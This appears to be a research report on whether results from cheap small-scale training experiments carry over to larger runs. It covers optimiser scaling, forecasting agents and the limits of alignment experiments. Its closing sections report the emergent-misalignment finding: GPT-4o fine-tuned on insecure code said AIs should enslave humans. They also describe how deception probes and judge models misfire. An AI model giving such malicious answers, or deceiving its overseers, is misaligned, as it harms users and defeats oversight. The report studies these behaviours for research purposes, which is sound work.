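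Settings can also make a real gain seem to shrink as models grow. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Ma, 2025) compared ten carefully tuned optimisers on models with 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters. The fastest, including Muon, trained the smallest models 1.4 times as fast as the standard optimiser, but the largest only 1.1 times as fast. If that trend continued, the advantage would soon disappear in larger models.

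*Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (2025) found a steady speed-up from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters, as long as the learning rate and the penalty on large weights followed the right rules as the model grew. With the wrong rules, the speed-up shrank quickly. Ma also tuned carefully, so it's still unclear which trend would hold in a much larger model. But whether Muon helps at ten times the size depends on how the other settings change with size.

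Ma warns that the ranking of two optimisers can reverse late in training, as the learning rate falls, so a comparison halfway through can pick the wrong one. An operator who saves compute by stopping long runs early risks this error. A short run with its own complete learning-rate schedule avoids it.

### Gains that grow with scale

Gundlach and colleagues studied gains that grow with scale rather than shrink. Earlier research had estimated that better algorithms made training language models about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. When the team removed the main innovations from small models, it could account for a factor of less than 10. The total was still below 100 after allowing for innovations it didn't test.

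To find the rest, the team trained Transformers and LSTMs, the design that Transformers replaced, at a range of sizes up to 29 million parameters. The compute-equivalent gain *f*(*C*) is the factor by which the new design cuts the computing needed to match the old design trained with *C*. If both follow scaling laws with the same irreducible loss, then

$$f(C) = \left(\frac{A_{\text{old}}}{A_{\text{new}}}\right)^{1/\alpha_{\text{new}}} C^{\,1-\alpha_{\text{old}}/\alpha_{\text{new}}}$$

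The gain is constant if the two exponents are equal, and grows with *C* if the new design has the larger exponent. The fitted exponents are 0.093 for the Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. With the fitted constants, 86.2 and 39.7, the formula gives a gain of about 7 at 10¹⁶ operations, 26 at 10¹⁸ and 340 at 10²². An agent running only the smallest experiments would have found that the Transformer was a good idea, but would have had no way of knowing how important it was.

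A small enough experiment might even have led researchers to reject the idea. If the fitted curves are extended downwards, they cross near 10¹³ operations, a thousandth of the compute used in the smallest runs in the fit, and the LSTM would be ahead below that point. A fit is unreliable that far outside its data, but Gundlach and colleagues raise the same possibility for future algorithms, which could hurt performance in small models but improve it in large ones. A pipeline that promotes only the winners of small experiments would miss such algorithms.

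The team extrapolates a total gain of 3,360 from all the innovations at 2023 computing budgets. Changing the difference between the exponents by 25% either lowers that total to 485 or raises it to 35,860, so the direction of the trend is much better established than its size. The team acknowledges that better settings for LSTMs might also narrow the gap, since few researchers have tried to scale them.

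Most individual changes showed no such growth. A Transformer without four later improvements, including the modern activation function, had an exponent of 0.089, which the team regards as practically the same as 0.093. Over a millionfold increase in computing, though, even that difference would multiply the gain by about 1.8, so exponent differences that are easy to dismiss in small experiments can still matter in the largest training runs.

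Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* classifies many past improvements as scale-dependent, meaning they lower the loss more when more compute is used. If this is right, someone writing questions to teach a forecaster about important ideas should care at least as much about how a gain changes with scale as about its size in one small model.

The combined gain from several changes can also be smaller than their separate gains imply. Multiplying the gains that Gundlach and colleagues measured one at a time gives a factor of 21.7, but the changes together gave only 7.9. A forecaster trained on single changes would therefore overestimate the gain from a bundle like Karpathy's 20 changes, unless its training records also included some combinations.

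### Measuring something that small models can do

Some abilities barely exist in small models. Koh, Suk and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting LLM Reasoning Performance with Small Proxy Model*, tracked models as they trained on up to 3.75 trillion tokens. On a test of competition mathematics, the larger models improved steadily, while the accuracy of a 1-billion-parameter model fluctuated and, if anything, fell. An operator who judged by the small model's accuracy would conclude that more training hurts performance.

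Their method, rBridge, instead scores the small model by the probability it gives to a much stronger model's written reasoning for each problem, with more weight on the words the stronger model was sure of. This score can improve long before the small model solves a single problem. Using proxies with 3.7 to 98 million parameters, rBridge correctly ordered 80.8% of pairs among 25 training data sets for a 1.2-billion-parameter target model. On the bell-curve scale, that accuracy would capture about 82% of the best gain.

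That test used two easier benchmarks because scores on the hard mathematics were too noisy even for the target model. The comparisons with 13- and 32-billion-parameter models are less informative for choosing data, because they follow small and large models as both train on more of the same text. Two scores that rise with training will correlate even if neither would help to choose between data sets.

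The quantity that transfers from a small model to a large one may also be one that nobody thought to record, such as the order in which skills fall behind. In *Small Models Scout Bottleneck Order for Large-Model Data Control*, Choi, Sung and colleagues (2026) trained a 70-million-parameter model on several skills at once, always giving more data to whichever skill was furthest behind. They then replayed that sequence of data on a 12-billion-parameter model, after a short trial to choose a starting point in it. The large model reached all its targets with 37.6% less training, even counting the small model's training. In a separate test, reversing the sequence removed most of the benefit. The size of the reduction is uncertain because there were only eight runs, and the skills were narrow.

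The same study took the standard approach and searched for the best fixed mixture on the small model. As the search went on, the small model's results kept improving, but the large model's went up and down. Something similar happened in *Olmix* when the optimisation was too exact.

### Why small runs can't vouch for themselves

*Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (König, Pawelczyk and colleagues, 2026) applies ideas from the social sciences to these problems. An experiment has internal validity if it shows that the change caused the effect, and external validity if the effect holds in the setting that matters. Small runs have very high internal validity because an operator can run the same system with and without the change as many times as necessary. Their weakness is external validity, and doing more small runs doesn't improve it.

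This is because any set of small results is consistent with more than one result at larger scale. In the example of the crossing curves, runs at sizes 1 and 10 fit both a power law in which B overtakes A and a curve in which A's lead shrinks to 0.02 and stays there. Only a larger run could show which is right. König and colleagues conclude that experiments with small models alone cannot establish whether results hold across scale, and that people who call a pattern a scaling law are usually claiming that they do. Abilities that appear only above a certain size are the extreme case, since small runs show no trace of them.

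Taken strictly, the argument rules out too much, because a check at a hundred times the size leaves the same doubt about a thousand times, and nobody can check a frontier run without paying for one. But past extrapolations give some evidence about whether the next one will work. König and colleagues cite a team that accurately predicted the performance of a 67-billion-parameter model from runs that used a thousandth of the compute. They also cite several reports that scaling laws fail when the composition of the training data changes. An operator can't prove that the next extrapolation will work, but can measure how often similar ones have worked over the same increase in scale.

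An inexpensive experiment can mislead even when it uses a full-sized model, because it may test a different intervention from the one of interest. For example, researchers who study how much private text a model memorises often fine-tune a finished model on that text several times, because retraining the model from scratch costs too much. Repeated fine-tuning makes models memorise more than ordinary pretraining does, so these experiments overstate the risk.

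### Building questions from several sizes

An operator who wants questions about scale has to spend part of the budget on larger runs. The invented cluster from the section on producing questions spends 7,200 dollars a day on 4,800 small runs. The same money could buy a spread of sizes:

| Size relative to the small run | Runs per day | Cost per run | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,400 | $1.50 | $3,600 |
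| 10 | 160 | $15 | $2,400 |
| 100 | 8 | $150 | $1,200 |

This leaves out the runs of the starting system, which every size needs but many interventions can share. The operator loses half the small runs but gets results at two sizes for 160 interventions a day. These results support new questions, such as whether an intervention's gain will grow or shrink with size, whether two interventions will swap ranks, and what the gain will be at size 10 given the result at size 1. In a month the operator would also have 240 results at size 100.

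The interventions for the larger runs should mostly be chosen at random. If only those that won the small comparison are tested, their gains will appear to shrink even when size makes no difference, because some of them won by luck. That sample would also miss interventions that fail in small models but work in large ones. With a random sample, the operator can directly estimate how often an intervention's effect changes sign between small and large models. With 160 pairs, the operator could measure a failure rate of around 10% to within about five percentage points, after setting aside changes whose gains are too close to zero to have a clear sign. With only 20 pairs and no failures, the true rate could still be as high as 14%.

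Each question has to specify how every other setting changes as the model grows. For example, "use the batch size that the formula gives for this depth" is the same intervention at 12 layers and at 26, but "use a batch of half a million tokens" is not. Where the budget allows, experimenters should also tune the learning rate for each recipe at each size. Otherwise, the answer will depend partly on which recipe happened to suit the default rate.

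A loss or a probability is usually a better measure than a pass mark, because it changes even in models too weak to pass. Before building thousands of questions on a new measure, the operator should also train a few dozen models at two sizes and check whether the measure ranks them in the same order at both. At the prices above, 30 such pairs would cost about 500 dollars.

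## Does skill at predicting cheap experiments extend to expensive ones?

Models trained on the results of cheap runs can make better predictions and choices about runs that use up to about ten times as much compute. Nobody has yet shown this for runs a hundred or a thousand times larger, where good predictions would save far more money. A prediction about a large model can fail because the forecaster misjudges the change being tested, or because that change has a different effect at the larger size.

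### How the errors combine

Suppose a forecaster's predictions have a correlation of 0.7 with the results of small experiments, and those results have a correlation of 0.75 with the results of the same changes in a large model. Both numbers are illustrative, but they are close to measured values described in earlier sections. If the predictions contain no other information about the effects of scale, their correlation with the large-model results is 0.7 × 0.75, or about 0.53. By the bell-curve rule, the forecaster's top-ranked idea would capture about 53% of the best available gain in the large model. Running all the small experiments and picking the winner would capture 75%.

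The product is right only if the predictions contain no information about the large results beyond what the small results already provide. Write *P* for the predictions, *S* for the small results and *L* for the large ones. The general formula is

$$r_{PL} = r_{PS}\,r_{SL} + \kappa\sqrt{(1-r_{PS}^2)(1-r_{SL}^2)}$$

Here *κ* is the partial correlation, which measures how strongly the predictions correlate with the large-scale results among changes that did equally well in the small model.

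| *κ* | Correlation with large results |
|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.29 |
| −0.3 | 0.38 |
| 0 | 0.53 |
| 0.3 | 0.67 |
| 0.5 | 0.76 |

Knowledge of how changes behave at larger scale makes *κ* positive. Suppose two changes each save three minutes in the small model, but one only compensates for a badly chosen learning rate, which the developer will tune anyway before the large run. A forecaster that accounts for this will rank the other change higher. What the forecaster learned from small models can also make *κ* negative. If high learning rates usually win in small models, a forecaster trained on those results may recommend them for large models too, where they do harm.

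Training can therefore improve forecasts of cheap experiments without improving forecasts of expensive ones. If it raised the forecasts' correlation with small results from 0.7 to 0.9 but lowered *κ* from 0.3 to −0.1, their correlation with large results would fall slightly, from 0.67 to 0.65. An operator who can afford to run the small experiment first needs the forecaster only for information that experiment can't provide. Combining the forecast with the small result adds nothing when *κ* is zero, but raises the correlation with the large result from 0.75 to 0.82 when *κ* is 0.5.

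### Training an agent on cheap runs

In *AutoLLMResearch*, Guo, Chawla and colleagues (2026) trained an agent on cheap experiments and tested it on more expensive ones. The agent chooses settings for a training run, sees the score and tries again, with a budget of one to five tries. It is instructed to estimate the score of several candidates before picking one, but the reward depends only on its picks.

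RL on real training runs would have cost far too much, so the team built LLMConfig-Gym, a table of finished experiments. When the agent proposes some settings, the software looks up the recorded score in less than a second. The table covers more than a million GPU-hours of experiments. Most come from earlier public studies, and the team added about 4,000 GPU-hours of its own RL runs. There are four tasks:

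| Task | What the agent chooses | Training experiments | Test experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model design | Width, depth and other dimensions | Medium GPT-2-style models | Large GPT-2-style models |
| Pretraining | Learning rate and batch size | 60 to 537 million parameters, 2 to 8 billion tokens | 215 to 537 million parameters, 20 to 100 billion tokens |
| RL | Learning rate, batch size and a penalty for drifting from the starting model | 3 billion parameters, 256 questions | 3 billion parameters, 768 or 1,536 questions |
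| Data mixture | Proportions of instruction data | 3 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |

The team sorts each task's experiments into low, medium and high cost. During training, the agent sees the best settings from the low-cost experiments and chooses settings for a medium-cost one. In the test, it sees the best settings from the medium-cost experiments and chooses settings for a high-cost one. For data mixtures, the three levels use models with 0.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. Because every training example moves up a cost level, the agent has a chance to learn how the best settings change with size.

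The reward is based on the regret of all the agent's tries. If the agent makes *T* different, valid choices with scores *y*₁ to *y*_T, where higher is better, the reward is

$$R = -\frac{T\,y_{\text{best}} - \sum_{t=1}^{T} y_t}{T\,(y_{\text{best}} - y_{\text{worst}})}$$

Repeated or invalid choices earn −1. Suppose the best possible score is 80 and the worst is 40, and the agent's three tries score 60, 70 and 80. The tries fall short of the best possible score by a total of 30 points, out of a possible 120, so the reward is −0.25. If only the best try counted, the reward would be zero, the maximum, even though the agent wasted two runs. Counting every try makes sense when each one is expensive.

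Before RL, the team trained the agent to imitate successful attempts. They sampled 20 attempts per training example and kept those that found the best settings. If none did, they cut off the end of a promising attempt, gave the model the best settings and asked it to write reasoning that led to them. RL then improved the agent's choices further.

### What the agent learned

The test scores each method only by the regret of its best try, from 0 for the best score to 1 for the worst. With two or more tries, the trained 4-billion-parameter agent had a regret of about 0.01 on model design, while every other method stayed above 0.2. Results for data mixtures were similar. The agent also had the lowest regret on pretraining and RL settings, where regret stayed above 0.25 for prompted models such as GPT-5 and above 0.3 for older methods that learn from past experiments.

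The comparison with GPT-5 is hard to interpret because Guo and colleagues describe the prompted models as tuning each experiment from scratch. Comparing versions of the same 4-billion-parameter model is more informative.

| Version of Qwen3-4B | Average regret |
|---|---|
| Untrained, without results from cheaper experiments | 0.302 |
| Untrained, without detailed descriptions | 0.281 |
| Untrained, with the full prompt | 0.247 |
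| RL only | 0.190 |
| Imitation only | 0.144 |
| Imitation, then RL | 0.035 |

Some of the improvement came from learning to use the software. The untrained model made successful calls on only 82.3% of its allotted tries, compared with 98.6% for the fully trained agent. But the versions trained with only imitation or only RL succeeded 97% to 98% of the time, and their regret was at least four times the final agent's, so better choices must explain much of the final drop in regret.

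The team also deliberately misled the agent in one test on the RL task, training it only on experiments whose best settings were the worst ones at test time. The agent did worse, but it recovered quickly once the team mixed in less misleading experiments. NAP, one of the older methods, had a regret of about 0.43 after the misleading training. With the normal training experiments, the agent's regret was about 0.02 and NAP's about 0.08. This gap is much smaller than the main comparison implies, where methods of NAP's type stayed above 0.3 on the same task, so the size of the agent's lead is uncertain.

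Guo and colleagues argue that the agent learned principles rather than just memorising settings. In the model-design task, it learned to avoid extremes, choosing the middle width both in training (512) and in the test (640), where 512 wasn't available. This rule transfers, but it is simple, and it suits a score that penalises both poor predictions and heavy computing.

The pretraining example is less convincing. The agent wrote that larger models need lower learning rates, citing best rates of 0.00195 at 268 million parameters and 0.00069 at 429 million. That trend implies a rate below 0.00069 for a model with 537 million parameters. The agent instead placed the rate between the two values, allowed for the extra training tokens, and chose 0.00195. The choice was good, with a result 0.67% better than the untrained model's. But the written reasoning does not fully explain it, perhaps because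 some of the reasoning the agent had learned to imitate was written by a model that already had the answer.

### How far it had to extrapolate

Guo and colleagues say their experiments go up to 7 billion parameters or 20 billion tokens, although two of the smaller test models trained on 80 and 100 billion tokens. The gap in scale between the training and test experiments matters more for this question, and it is modest. The pretraining test runs use 3 to 12.5 times as much compute (parameters times tokens) as the largest training run. None of the test models has more parameters than the largest training model, so this task covers longer training but not larger models. In the RL task, the model size stays the same and the test runs go through 3 to 12 times as many questions in total. The data-mixture task roughly doubles the number of parameters.

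The agent also chooses from short lists, which an agent that proposes new ideas would not have. The RL task has only 18 combinations of settings, so five tries cover more than a quarter of them. The published example of the model-design task has 20 candidates, and the best of five random picks would rank between third and fourth on average. The scores in the model-design task may also be estimates, because the table uses a small neural network to score designs that nobody evaluated directly.

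Step Law, the study that supplied the pretraining runs, had already fitted a formula that gives the best learning rate and batch size as power laws of model size and data size. It would have been a natural method to include, but the comparison had no formula for extrapolating good settings.

If such agents do work, the savings could be large. Guo and colleagues estimate that their method would cut total GPU-hours by a factor of 3.6 over 30 expensive tasks, though they extrapolated from only a few. They also give a break-even condition for the cost of training. Suppose the agent needs 1,200 cheap runs for training and then saves five expensive runs per task. It would break even after 24 tasks if an expensive run costs ten times as much as a cheap one, or after three if it costs a hundred times as much.

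### Forecasting the loss of larger models

In *Configuration-to-Performance Scaling Law with Neural Ansatz*, Zhang, Wen and Ma (2026) fine-tuned a 1.7-billion-parameter language model to predict a training run's final loss from its full list of settings. They trained it on 3,225 runs of models with fewer than 430 million parameters, then tested it on 1,109 runs of larger models, with up to 1.2 billion parameters and up to ten times the compute of any run in the training set. The runs came from Step Law and Marin, an open project that compared optimisers.

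The table compares average errors with those of a fitted scaling law, which uses only model size and data size, and of a standard method based on decision trees.

| Source | Forecaster | Error on familiar sizes | Error on larger models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marin | Language model | 0.011 | 0.017 |
| Marin | Decision trees | 0.019 | 0.033 |
| Marin | Scaling law | 0.057 | 0.024 |
| Step Law | Language model | 0.010 | 0.022 |
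| Step Law | Decision trees | 0.010 | 0.025 |
| Step Law | Scaling law | 0.070 | 0.044 |

On the Marin runs, the language model's error was 81% lower than the scaling law's at familiar model sizes, but only 30% lower on larger models. When Zhang and colleagues fitted a separate scaling law for each optimiser, the gap on larger models fell to 20%. The decision trees were much more accurate than the scaling law at familiar sizes but less accurate on the larger Marin models, so predicting small experiments well doesn't guarantee predicting large ones well.

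Training the language model to predict only the difference between a run's loss and the scaling law's prediction helped it extrapolate. The scaling law supplied the broad trend, and the model learned how the other settings affected the loss. Other developers who want to forecast gains could likewise ask a model to correct a simple extrapolation.

When Zhang and colleagues used the model to choose settings for larger models, it tended to recommend learning rates that were too high, especially for the models furthest from its training data. They suspect that it was biased towards the higher rates that suit small models. The model, which had learned from thousands of runs, still achieved about the same loss as Step Law's short formula, which was designed for this task. Unlike the formula, it can also take other settings into account. For example, it correctly predicted that strong weight decay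 (the penalty on large weights) would help an optimiser called Lion in larger models but hurt the more common AdamW.

All the larger runs came from the same two projects as the training runs, which may have made them easier to predict. Zhao and colleagues retrained this type of forecaster for their study of training curves, and its skill fell from 0.79 to 0.28 when they removed runs from the same sweep as the test run. Zhang and colleagues don't expect their forecaster to handle a completely new model design or data set without further training.

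### Reasons to expect transfer

Small and large models share many mechanisms. Both follow the same update rules, and a learning rate that is too high makes either one unstable. A forecaster that learned such causes from small experiments could apply them at any size. But models may not use what they know when they forecast. Zhao and colleagues showed models two completed training curves and asked which settings had produced which. The strongest models were right 82% to 86% of the time. When the team instead used the same models' forecasts to match settings to curves, the matches were close to chance. Training on forecasts might help models use what they already know.

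Records of experiments at several sizes can also show a forecaster how effects change with scale. *SLDBench v2* (Meng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well untrained agents find such trends. The agents receive results from cheaper experiments and write a formula to predict the results of hidden runs at larger scales. Across 30 tasks, eight agents had median R² values between 0.72 and 0.75, compared with 0.46 for a standard power law. The team deliberately chose tasks on which that power law did poorly, so the agents' lead would probably be smaller on ordinary tasks.

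When the agents had to choose and pay for the experiments themselves, their median R² fell to between 0.24 and 0.57. Agents that bought every available experiment did as well as those that received all the results at the start, so the drop came from the choice of experiments. The agents preferred cheap experiments, which often left out conditions that mattered at larger scales. With the standard power law, buying experiments across each group's price range worked better than buying only the cheapest in each group. This is another reason to include some larger runs in a collection of training questions.

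Research on easy-to-hard generalisation is a looser parallel. It tests whether training a model on easy problems makes it better at hard ones, which matters when people can't reliably label the hard ones. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (2024) reports that models trained on easy questions sometimes did as well on hard questions as models trained on hard ones. The tests used models with up to 70 billion parameters and questions ranging from third-grade science to university level.

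Later results are less encouraging. *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024) found that a 7-billion-parameter model did best after training on problems of every difficulty, and did worse when the training problems were easier or harder than the test problems. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) sorted questions from six benchmarks into ten difficulty levels. Across several model families and sizes, training helped significantly less as the gap between the training and test levels grew. If the same is true of experiments, training on small runs should help most with predicting runs that are only slightly larger.

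The parallel is imperfect. The model may already have read the answer to a hard science question, so training on easy questions may simply teach it to use that knowledge. The result of a new frontier run isn't in any training text. On the other hand, many expensive runs are easy to predict, for example when a change has helped by the same amount at every smaller size.

### Reasons to expect failure

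If an effect appears only in large models, a forecaster might predict it from theory or published reports, but training on small experiments would teach the forecaster to predict no effect.

The limits on performance also change with size. Developers can freely choose the batch size of a small run, but Zhang and colleagues point out that a large cluster needs large batches to keep all its chips busy. So a change that works only with small batches may be useless in an expensive run, even if its effect on learning is the same at both sizes.

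In *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026), an agent tuned a 5.8-million-parameter image classifier with 10 categories, then moved to a 22-million-parameter model with 100 categories and kept its old settings without checking them. Turning off mixup, which blends pairs of training images, had raised accuracy by 0.68 percentage points in the small setup, but turning it on raised accuracy by 0.77 points in the larger one. The agent rechecked its settings only after a person prompted it. Model size may not fully explain the reversal, because the number of categories also changed, but expensive experiments often differ from cheap ones in several ways. The paper recommends recording the conditions under which each finding holds and retesting the most important findings when those conditions change.

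The hardest problem to fix is the small number of results from large experiments. Suppose a laboratory has five frontier-scale results, and its forecaster's predictions correlate with them at 0.6. The 95% confidence interval for the true correlation runs from −0.60 to 0.97, so the forecaster could be excellent or worse than chance.

### What human forecasters show

A similar question in human forecasting is whether people who predict near events well also predict distant ones well. The main long-range evidence is *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024). In 1988 and 1997, forecasters estimated the probability that certain countries would become declared nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also forecast changes to national borders. The researchers scored the forecasts in 2022.

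Specialists in nuclear proliferation had an average Brier score of 0.034, compared with 0.057 for other forecasters (lower is better). Specialists in border disputes had no advantage (0.097 against 0.092). Errors also grew with time about 2.5 times as fast on the border questions. This fits the idea that useful knowledge keeps some of its value at long range. But there were only 13 forecasters in 1988 and 34 in 1997, and just three countries on the list became declared nuclear powers. The study compares groups and topics, so it doesn't show whether the individuals who were best at five-year forecasts were also best at 25-year ones.

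Two larger projects come closer to answering that question, but neither does. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* describes a 2022 tournament with 169 subject experts and superforecasters (people with outstanding forecasting records). Participants' accuracy on the 38 questions with known answers had almost no correlation with their estimates of long-term risks to humanity. Nobody yet knows which long-term estimates are right, so this doesn't show that skill at short-range forecasting fails to extend to long-range forecasting. The institute expects to compare short- and medium-range accuracy after more questions resolve in 2030.

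*Forecasting Social Science* covers 100 projects and 53,298 forecasts of research results made between 2020 and 2024. People who were accurate on one study tended to be accurate on others. The average forecast was informative but overestimated the effects, and more confident people were less accurate. The results do not test whether accuracy on small experiments carries over to larger ones.

Randomised trials might provide better human evidence. Manifund's *I will pay 30 superforecasters to make forecasts of long-run treatment effects*, a funding proposal, planned to use them to measure how forecasting accuracy declines with time. Trials resemble machine learning experiments more closely than world politics does, because both measure the effect of a deliberate change. However, long-range forecasts are difficult largely because the world changes in the meantime, whereas a large training run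 may start the day after the small one. The human results are therefore weak evidence for or against skill at predicting cheap experiments extending to expensive ones.

Individual forecasters in the tournament failed to beat a simple method that extended current trends. Anyone who claims that a model has learned to predict expensive experiments should therefore compare its predictions with an equally simple extrapolation.

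### A decisive test

A direct test would be to train a forecaster on experiments up to one size and then have it predict the results of experiments 10, 100 and 1,000 times larger. The operator would choose interventions and scale the other settings as the previous section described, and seal the results until every forecast has been submitted. The runs should be new and private. Guo and colleagues removed data set names from their prompts to reduce leakage, but much of their table comes from public studies that a language model may have read.

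At the invented prices from earlier sections, where the smallest run costs $1.50, the test is affordable:

| Size relative to the largest training experiment | Questions | Cost per run | Total | 95% interval for a measured correlation of 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 400 | $15 | $6,000 | 0.53 to 0.66 |
| 100 | 100 | $150 | $15,000 | 0.46 to 0.71 |
| 1,000 | 40 | $1,500 | $60,000 | 0.35 to 0.77 |

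The total cost is $81,000, not counting repeats or runs of the starting system. The intervals assume the questions are independent, which they may not be. Rethink Priorities raises this problem for long-range forecasts, since one event such as a pandemic can throw off hundreds of them at once. Similarly, if the rule for setting the learning rate fails at size 1,000, it could spoil all 40 results. Using several starting systems would reduce this risk.

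The trained forecaster needs at least three baselines. The same model without the training shows what the training added. A copy trained on the same questions with their results shuffled shows how much of the improvement comes from learning the format. A fitted curve that extrapolates well shows whether the task needs a language model at all. Beating only the most common scaling law would be weak evidence that it does, because *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that this law predicts poorly across a 50-fold gap in compute and gets worse as the gap grows, while a different formula extrapolated better.

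Each forecaster should answer every question twice, once without the small-scale results for that intervention and once with them. If the trained model beats the untrained one only without those results, it has learned to predict small experiments but nothing more about how effects change with scale. If it also beats the untrained model with them, the training has raised *κ*. If it falls further behind the untrained model as the experiments get larger, it has probably learned patterns that hold only at small scale. The operator should also separately score the interventions whose effect changes sign with scale, because a forecaster can do well overall by assuming that every small-scale gain carries over.

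Parts of this test already exist. Meng and colleagues keep the results of the larger runs hidden and score predictions with separate software, but they don't first train the agents on questions about cheap experiments. *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) fitted a formula for dividing an RL budget, using runs of 1 to 8 units of compute on models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, then tested its recommendation at 32 units on a 14-billion-parameter model, with three seeds. The recommended division beat the alternatives by 4.0 to 8.4 percentage points. This was a real prediction about a larger run, but only one, at four times the compute of the largest run used to fit the formula.

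An operator could train a second forecaster on experiments of mixed sizes, such as 1, 3 and 10, with the same total budget, and test it on the same sealed questions at sizes 100 and 1,000. If it beats the forecaster trained only on the smallest size, future training should use fewer questions and a wider range of sizes. Size 1,000 is still far below frontier runs, but how the forecaster's lead changes between 10, 100 and 1,000 would give a laboratory some basis for deciding how far to trust it at larger sizes.

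## Which alignment research questions can be turned into cheap experiments?

Alignment research tries to make AI systems behave as their developers intend. Many of its questions concern behaviour that an operator can produce and measure in a small model within an hour. Others depend on words such as "deceptive", which researchers have no agreed way to measure. Still others concern systems or situations that nobody can test yet.

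| Kind of question | Example | What a cheap experiment can measure | What stays open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed measure | Does a fine-tuning set change unrelated behaviour? | How often the behaviour occurs before and after | Whether larger models react the same way |
| Agreed measure | Does a detector find a trait that the operator trained into a model? | The share of cases it catches | Whether it finds traits that nobody planted |
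| Agreed measure | Can a strong model learn well from a weak supervisor's labels? | Accuracy against hidden correct labels | Whether this works where nobody has correct labels |
| Disputed measure | Is the model deceptive? | A score from a judge or detector | Whether the score reflects intent |
| No deciding experiment | Do these test results justify trusting a more capable successor? | Each test score separately | The overall judgement |

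The same experiment can belong in different rows, depending on what the researcher claims. A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally as it processes text. An operator who trains a model to lie about one topic knows which answers are lies and can count how many the probe catches. Claiming that the probe detects deception in general is riskier. *Position* (Gupta, Nutter and colleagues, 2026), a paper on standards of evidence in this field, reports that two published probes often flagged honest material as deceptive when it looked dishonest, such as sarcasm or a translation of somebody else's lie.

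Language models that act as judges have similar problems. When Gupta and colleagues rescored the same answers with different judges and slightly different cut-off rules, the share counted as misaligned ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%. They also audited a deception benchmark whose makers reported 97.1% agreement with human raters, and found that in 18% of its scenarios the prompt lacked the facts needed to tell whether an answer was deceptive.

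An operator can still ask what score a specific version of a judge will give, but a forecaster trained on such questions learns to predict the judge's behavior.

Measuring each test better isn't enough for the last row of the table. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis et al., 2026) describes "fuzzy" tasks that people find hard to supervise, such as combining many related pieces of evidence into one safety assessment. If the errors of ten tests have a pairwise correlation of 0.5, the tests together reduce noise only as much as 1.8 independent tests would, and the correlation may be unknown. Small experiments also usually miss rare failures. If a model fails once in a million conversations, an experiment with 10,000 conversations has a 99% chance of missing the failure.

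### A result that surprised its discoverers

In early 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues at the nonprofit Truthful AI ran a fairly small experiment and got a result they hadn't expected. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for code, each answered with code that contained an undisclosed security flaw. As Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025) describes, the model then gave malicious answers to harmless questions unrelated to programming. When a researcher asked for philosophical thoughts, for example, it answered that AIs should enslave humans. It gave malicious answers 20% of the time on a selected set of questions and 5.9% of the time on a larger set, while the original GPT-4o almost never gave them.

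The team called this emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment*, a talk by team member Evans (2025), describes two controls. Training on secure code caused no misalignment, and neither did training on insecure code when the user had asked for it and explained why. Training a model to write insecure code was therefore not enough on its own to cause the effect.

Betley told Quanta Magazine that the finding was "totally accidental". The team had been studying whether models can describe their own behaviour, and started asking the fine-tuned model about humans, boredom and marriage only after it rated its own alignment at 40 out of 100. A skilled forecaster might have predicted the answers, but only if somebody had thought to ask for a prediction. An operator who ran the same broad set of behaviour tests after every fine-tuning run would have found the effect without a hunch.

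Remembering that a result was surprising is also weaker evidence than predictions collected before the run. Models have probably read about the original experiment's result, so it's too late to collect their predictions of it, but an operator can still collect predictions for new data sets and new models.

### What replications changed

The first results suggested that larger models were more vulnerable. GPT-3.5 Turbo gave fewer malicious answers than GPT-4o, and the small GPT-4o mini gave none unless the researchers asked for code. Evans later reported a stronger effect in GPT-4.1.

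*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters on 13 fine-tuning sets. It measured eight kinds of bad behaviour separately and expressed each increase as a fraction of the largest increase possible from the starting rate, so a rise from 50% to 65% counts as 0.30. The average shift ranged from 0.565 for a 14-billion-parameter Ministral model to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. Model size barely predicted the shift in these results (rank correlation −0.12). Qwen3.8-27B's near-zero shift may be due to the training method, which left much of that model's unusual architecture unchanged.

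The original eight questions also missed some changes. Averaged over the eight models, training on insecure code produced a misalignment rate of 0.00 on those questions, but discrimination rose by 0.18 on the new scale. Domingues and colleagues compared pairs of fine-tuned models that had identical rates on the eight questions. In a typical pair, the models differed by 0.28 on at least one behaviour, four times what measurement noise would produce.

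Even within one model, the same fine-tuning can have different effects at different stages of training. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a series of pretraining checkpoints (saved versions of a partly trained model) on insecure code. Some became more misaligned and others slightly safer. A forecaster that had learned only that insecure code makes models misaligned would get many of these cases wrong.

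### Can anyone predict it now?

Evans ended the talk by asking whether researchers could predict such behaviour in advance instead of discovering it by accident. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, found a regular pattern. They fine-tuned five models on unsafe advice in one domain, such as medicine, and measured how often the models gave unsafe advice in that domain and in others, such as DIY. If *p*_in is the rate in the training domain and *p*_out the rate in another, then

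$$\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{out}}) \approx \alpha + \beta\,\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{in}})$$

Here Φ⁻¹ turns a rate into a position on a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. Take the invented values *α* = −0.7 and *β* = 0.6. A model that gives unsafe medical advice 50% of the time would then give unsafe DIY advice 24% of the time, and a model that gives unsafe medical advice 90% of the time would give unsafe DIY advice 53% of the time.

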